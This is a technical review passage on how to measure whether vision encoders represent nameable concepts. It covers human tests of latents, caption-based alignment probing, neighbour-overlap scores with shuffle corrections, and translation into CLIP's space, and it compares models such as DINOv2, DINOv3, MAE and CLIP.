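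One remedy is to use a model that can see the images. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), such a model describes a feature from up to five strongly activating examples, then decides which of a set of new examples match the description. Adding heatmaps of where the feature activates raised F1 by about 0.2 in early results. However, the negative examples are random, so the model can still identify matches by their backgrounds.

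Another check is to give people the example-based test for a sample of the low-scoring latents. If they choose the right images for a latent, it has a visible concept that the captions or the language model missed.

Testing with people is expensive, but the cost depends on the study design. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Colin and colleagues collected only a few answers per latent, which let them cover about 6,000 latents with around 440 participants at $2.95 each, or roughly $1,300 in pay.

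They chose this design after a pilot with 80 DINOv2 units, which suggested that testing more units improves the estimate of an encoder's average score more than collecting extra answers about each unit. With 60 of the 80 units, the average varied by only 0.006. That figure slightly understates the error, because the 60 came from the same 80 units used as the reference. The spread of the smaller samples implies an error of about 0.013 for the whole encoder, which is still small.

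A few answers per latent are enough to compare encoders, but not to support a claim about a particular latent or cluster. Laina and colleagues collected 60 answers for each cluster, and even with that many, a score of 80% has a 95% interval from about 68% to 89%.

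## Testing how closely image representations agree with language

Human tests can reveal concepts that are missing from every list of labels, but they examine one cluster, unit or latent at a time. Comparing images with text also works without a list, and it gives a score for the whole representation. Captions mention whatever their writers noticed, so a large set of them covers far more concepts than any fixed vocabulary. If an image encoder puts two photographs close together, and a text encoder that has never received an image puts their captions close together, the photographs probably share something that people can put into words.

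An evaluator can measure how closely image representations agree with language by training a small layer to match images with captions, or by checking, without training, whether images and their captions have the same neighbours.

### Training a layer to match images with captions

Zhang, Yang and Agrawal (2024), in *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models*, introduced alignment probing, which resembles linear probing but uses captions instead of class labels. They freeze an image encoder and a text encoder and add a linear layer to each. The layers turn image i and caption j into vectors xᵢ and yⱼ in the same space, both scaled to length 1. The estimated probability that the image and caption belong together is:

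p = σ(t · (xᵢ·yⱼ) − b)

Here t and b are constants. Training raises p for the true pairs and lowers it for every other combination in the batch.

The evaluator then scores the layers on new data. In retrieval, the evaluator ranks all the images for each caption and all the captions for each image. R@10 is the share of these rankings with a correct match in the top ten. In zero-shot classification, the evaluator turns each class name into a short caption, such as "a photo of a zebra", and predicts the class whose caption is closest to the image.

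Zhang and colleagues trained the layers on 2.2 million captioned web images and tested retrieval on COCO. They kept the text encoder fixed and varied the image encoder. Most encoders had an R@10 between 50% and 75%. DINOv2 did best, and its version with 86 million parameters beat AIM-L, which has 1 billion. MAE did much worse than the rest.

### Why linear accuracy is the weaker guide

Across these encoders, the alignment score correlated at 0.991 with nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet and at 0.847 with linear-probe accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that matching images with text depends more on how well an encoder clusters similar images than on whether a linear classifier can separate them.

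This strengthens the case against using linear accuracy as a guide to semantics, but 0.847 is still a strong correlation. Linear accuracy accounts for about 72% of the variance in alignment (0.847 squared), and nearest-neighbour accuracy accounts for about 98%. Choosing an encoder by its linear score would usually yield one that aligns well with text. The main exception is MAE, which has a high linear score but aligns poorly. MAE also does badly on nearest neighbours, so it raises the nearest-neighbour correlation and lowers the linear one. Without MAE, the two correlations would probably be closer.

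The result is a little surprising, because the alignment layer is linear and so could in principle undo a stretch that spoils the nearest neighbours, just as a linear probe can. But a probe for zebras needs to find only one direction and is trained on labelled zebras, while the alignment layer needs a single map that works for every caption. When training it, gradient descent probably learns the directions with the most variance first. ImageNet's classes and COCO's captions are also mostly about objects, so neither correlation is much evidence about materials or textures.

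### Comparing neighbours without training

The second procedure needs n images with one caption each. For every image, the evaluator finds its k nearest neighbours among the other images, finds the k nearest neighbours of its caption among the other captions, and counts how many pairs appear in both lists:

overlap = average over i of |image neighbours of i ∩ caption neighbours of i| / k

In an invented example with five pairs and k = 2, the captions are "a zebra grazing", "a horse grazing", "a striped shirt", "a plain shirt" and "a man in a shirt playing a horn".

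| Pair | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Horse, striped shirt | Horse, man | 0.5 |
| Horse | Zebra, man | Zebra, man | 1 |
| Striped shirt | Zebra, plain shirt | Plain shirt, man | 0.5 |
| Plain shirt | Striped shirt, man | Striped shirt, man | 1 |
| Man | Plain shirt, horse | Plain shirt, striped shirt | 0.5 |

The average is 0.7. People can easily name the stripes that the zebra and the shirt share, but the caption didn't mention them, so the image encoder gets a lower score for putting the two next to each other.

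Unrelated vectors would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here, so a score of 0.7 is not as high as it sounds. Of the 120 ways to pair five images with five captions, 40 score 0.7, so a random pairing would do as well a third of the time. Many studies use 1,024 pairs and k = 10, which lowers the chance level to 0.0098.

### Shuffling the pairs

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) turn this kind of shuffling into a general correction. They shuffle the pairs many times, take a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero, and rescale so that perfect agreement still scores 1.

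The correction matters most when evaluators search for the best-matching pair of layers. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 36 have 864 pairs of layers, and the best of 864 scores will be above average even if the models' representations are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search for each shuffle and compare the best real score with the best score from each shuffle.

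They applied this correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that vision and language models converge on one shared representation as they grow. The trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare all the distances at once, but neighbour overlap between images and text remained significant. The two kinds of model agree on which items are close rather than on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) supports this by finding that, across 204 pairs of models, corrected agreement fell substantially when neighbours also had to have nearly the same cosine similarity in both models.

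Shuffling all the captions tests only whether there is any agreement. As with control labels for probes, a stricter version would shuffle captions only among images of the same kind, such as dogs, to test whether the agreement extends to differences among dogs.

### How the score depends on the number of images

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that agreement is mostly of this coarse kind. They compared DINOv2 with a language model while increasing the number of pairs searched for neighbours. With k = 10, overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but more than 99% of the neighbours differ.

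As the set of images grows, each model's nearest neighbours become closer by that model's own standard. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's neighbours might be other cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions that name the same make. Overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the set grew, so the measure doesn't fall sharply for every pair of models. Overlap between images and text also remained stable when k was kept at 1% of the set.

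A published overlap score therefore means little without both k, the number of neighbours, and n, the number of images. With the usual 10 neighbours among 1,024 images, the score measures whether two models agree on the closest 1%, and they may agree just because they group images into the same broad categories.

### Where DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE agree with text

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) compared large DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE models with 23 language models, using 1,024 pairs and k = 10.

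On Wikipedia images, agreement appeared mainly in the later layers. The highest score was 0.143, between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B. The final layers never gave the highest score, as with some linear probes. Compressing the vectors to about 100 dimensions preserved most of the agreement, although the language models' vectors have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

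The captions made a large difference. Wikipedia's are short and noisy. On COCO, and on DOCCI, which has long descriptions written by people, the DINO models paired with text-embedding models scored above 0.3. Two vision models score around 0.5 or a little higher. The table shows the scores of three models that trained on images paired with text:

| Model | Wikipedia | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
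| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

The DINO pairs beat CLIP and SigLIP 2 on COCO and DOCCI, even though no part of them was trained to match images with captions. This doesn't show that DINOv3 encodes more nameable content than SigLIP 2, because SigLIP 2's training compares images with captions but never images with other images. SigLIP 2 can therefore match a photograph to its caption even if the two have different neighbours in their respective sets. Low overlap between neighbours is thus poor evidence that an encoder lacks nameable content.

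Herbst and colleagues also included untrained networks as a baseline, which earlier studies of this kind had left out. Shuffled pairs can't replace this baseline, because an untrained encoder that groups images by colour may already separate forests from beaches, as their captions do.

It is less clear whether the choice of language model matters. On Wikipedia captions, Koepke and colleagues found that recent, more capable language models no longer agree more with DINOv2. On DOCCI, Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between a language model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with DINOv3, whether or not the agreement was corrected for chance. Using the same language model and captions for every image encoder is the safest way to compare them.

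### What kind of training produces agreement

Another November study, *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agreement comes from contrastive learning. The researchers trained image and text encoders on COCO, some to minimise the contrastive loss and others to maximise it. Overlap rose when both encoders minimised the loss and fell to chance when either one maximised it.

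They also measured this loss on 14 released vision models, including DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. Models with a lower loss agreed more with text, with a correlation of about 0.9, while model size had a weak negative correlation with agreement. This fits the finding about nearest neighbours, because the loss is low when copies of one image lie closer together than different images do. But the 14 models come from only four families, so the result may mostly reflect differences between families. The rank correlation on COCO was only 0.70, which suggests a few extreme models account for part of the 0.9.

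In another experiment, an image encoder trained with this loss and no labels agreed more closely with captions than encoders trained on COCO's labels did. Those labels name only objects, while a caption may also mention the setting and what people are doing. Training on a short list of labels can apparently make an encoder agree less with ordinary descriptions.

### Shared content that neighbours miss

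*What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an image representation can share a lot with text and still place different items near each other. The paper compares chest CT scans with the radiologists' reports. The best-matched directions in the two sets of vectors had a correlation of 0.87, but all the shared directions together held only 0.5–10.5% of the variance in the image vectors, so the distances between scans mostly reflected the rest. A method that matched scans with reports by comparing distances, without any known pairs, did no better than chance.

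Stretching the shared directions eightfold left the correlations essentially unchanged. After this change, the method worked, although it reversed some directions that had to be corrected. Alternatively, a linear map trained on just 200 scan–report pairs detected medical findings with an AUROC of 0.754, compared with 0.733 for a model trained end to end on about 20,000 patients.

Like k-means clusters, neighbour overlap can therefore miss a concept that accounts for little of the variance. Alignment probing, which trains a layer, can find that concept, but its success depends partly on its training pairs. It helps to use both methods. If alignment probing succeeds but overlap is low, the encoder probably contains nameable information that has little influence on which images it places close together.

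### Using CLIP to name what an encoder represents

Neither of these scores names a concept. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, get names by translating an encoder's vectors into CLIP's space. For each ImageNet training image, let z be the encoder's vector and c be CLIP's. They choose a matrix W and a vector b to minimise the average of:

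‖Wᵀz + b − c‖²

CLIP also gives a vector for any phrase, such as "red food". The cosine similarity between that vector and Wᵀz + b measures how well the phrase fits the image. After training the map once, the evaluator can test any number of phrases without labelled examples.

Self-supervised vision transformers sorted images into 17 broad groups, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. Most of the encoders also beat CLIP at naming colours. This is good evidence that they represent colour, since all the information in the translated vector comes from the encoder's own vector. For an ImageNet classifier, the similarities predicted 28 labelled attributes with an average AUROC of 0.8.

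Most encoders did barely better than chance at naming digits. A likely reason is that the map learned little about digits, because they are rarely important in ImageNet photographs. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders may not encode what distinguishes one digit from another, but that seems doubtful, at least for DINO, whose clusters matched handwritten digits well in the large clustering study by Lowe and colleagues. CLIP itself also did poorly on digits. A failure can therefore come from the encoder, the map or CLIP, and a linear probe with digit labels would help to tell which.

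Successes can mislead too. Like a probe, the map may confuse concepts that often occur together, such as "koala" and "in a tree".

Moayeri and colleagues also reversed the process. They translated the weight vectors that three classifiers use for ImageNet's classes and fed them to a language model, which produced a word for each. People judged the word relevant to the class in 92–95% of cases. This is a lenient test, because "dog" would be relevant to more than a hundred classes.

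### What the captions contribute

An alignment layer learns from captions, so its score depends on them as well as on the encoder. In a test with DINOv2, Zhang and colleagues replaced short web captions with long ones generated by a vision-language model. With both encoders frozen, the share of captions that retrieved the right image as the top result rose from 26.2% to 31.4%, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 51.8% to 48.4%. Long captions seem to help with matching whole scenes, and short ones with naming the main object. This test used a more flexible layer than the alignment probe, but the main comparison of encoders also relied partly on the long captions.

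Even long captions leave out much that is visible. Koepke and colleagues used a model to describe ImageNet photographs in up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models improved as the descriptions grew to 100–250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. They conclude that vision and language models organise the same information differently. That may be right, but longer descriptions can still omit the same things, such as exact shapes and shades. Their evidence that the disagreement is mainly about fine detail is also mixed, because agreement with text reached 77–85% of the level between vision models for distances between images of one class, but only 51–58% for distances over all the images.

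Several captions for one image cause a different problem. If the evaluator treats each caption as a separate item, a caption's nearest neighbours may be other captions of the same photograph, which lowers the overlap even if the models haven't changed. Averaging the captions' vectors is better. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) found that a linear map between DINOv2 and language models became more accurate with each caption added to the average, up to about ten. Averaging didn't help when the pairs were shuffled.

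Text inside the photographs can also raise agreement. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, placed printed words on photographs and examined which words the encoders represented similarly. In the two largest DINOv3 models, a country's capital was among the ten words nearest to the country 60% of the time, compared with 1.7% for an untrained network. DINOv2 and MAE did no better than the untrained network. A large DINOv3 model might therefore use a shop's sign to match a photograph of the shop with its caption. Removing images with visible text would show how much this matters.

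### Finding out which concepts are shared

Two encoders can have the same agreement score for different reasons. One might group images by object and the other by setting, and captions mention both.

Editing the images helps show what the agreement depends on. In the same 2025 study of DINOv2, converting photographs to grey didn't significantly reduce agreement with the captions. Removing the background reduced it, and removing the objects reduced it more. So the score depends mainly on objects and their surroundings, and an encoder could lose most of its colour information without its score dropping noticeably. Editing the captions could test other concepts. For instance, an evaluator could add the objects' materials to each caption and check whether agreement rises more for one encoder than for another.

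Separate zero-shot scores for different concepts are also more informative than one retrieval score. Zhang and colleagues aligned DINOv2 with a strong text encoder, using 23 million image–text pairs and a more flexible layer. The aligned model scored 63.5% on textures and 44.6% on makes of car, while a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs scored 60.4% and 89.6%. The gap on cars resembles the one between CLIP and DINO in the controlled comparison, but here it could also arise because the alignment data names too few makes of car for the layer to learn them.
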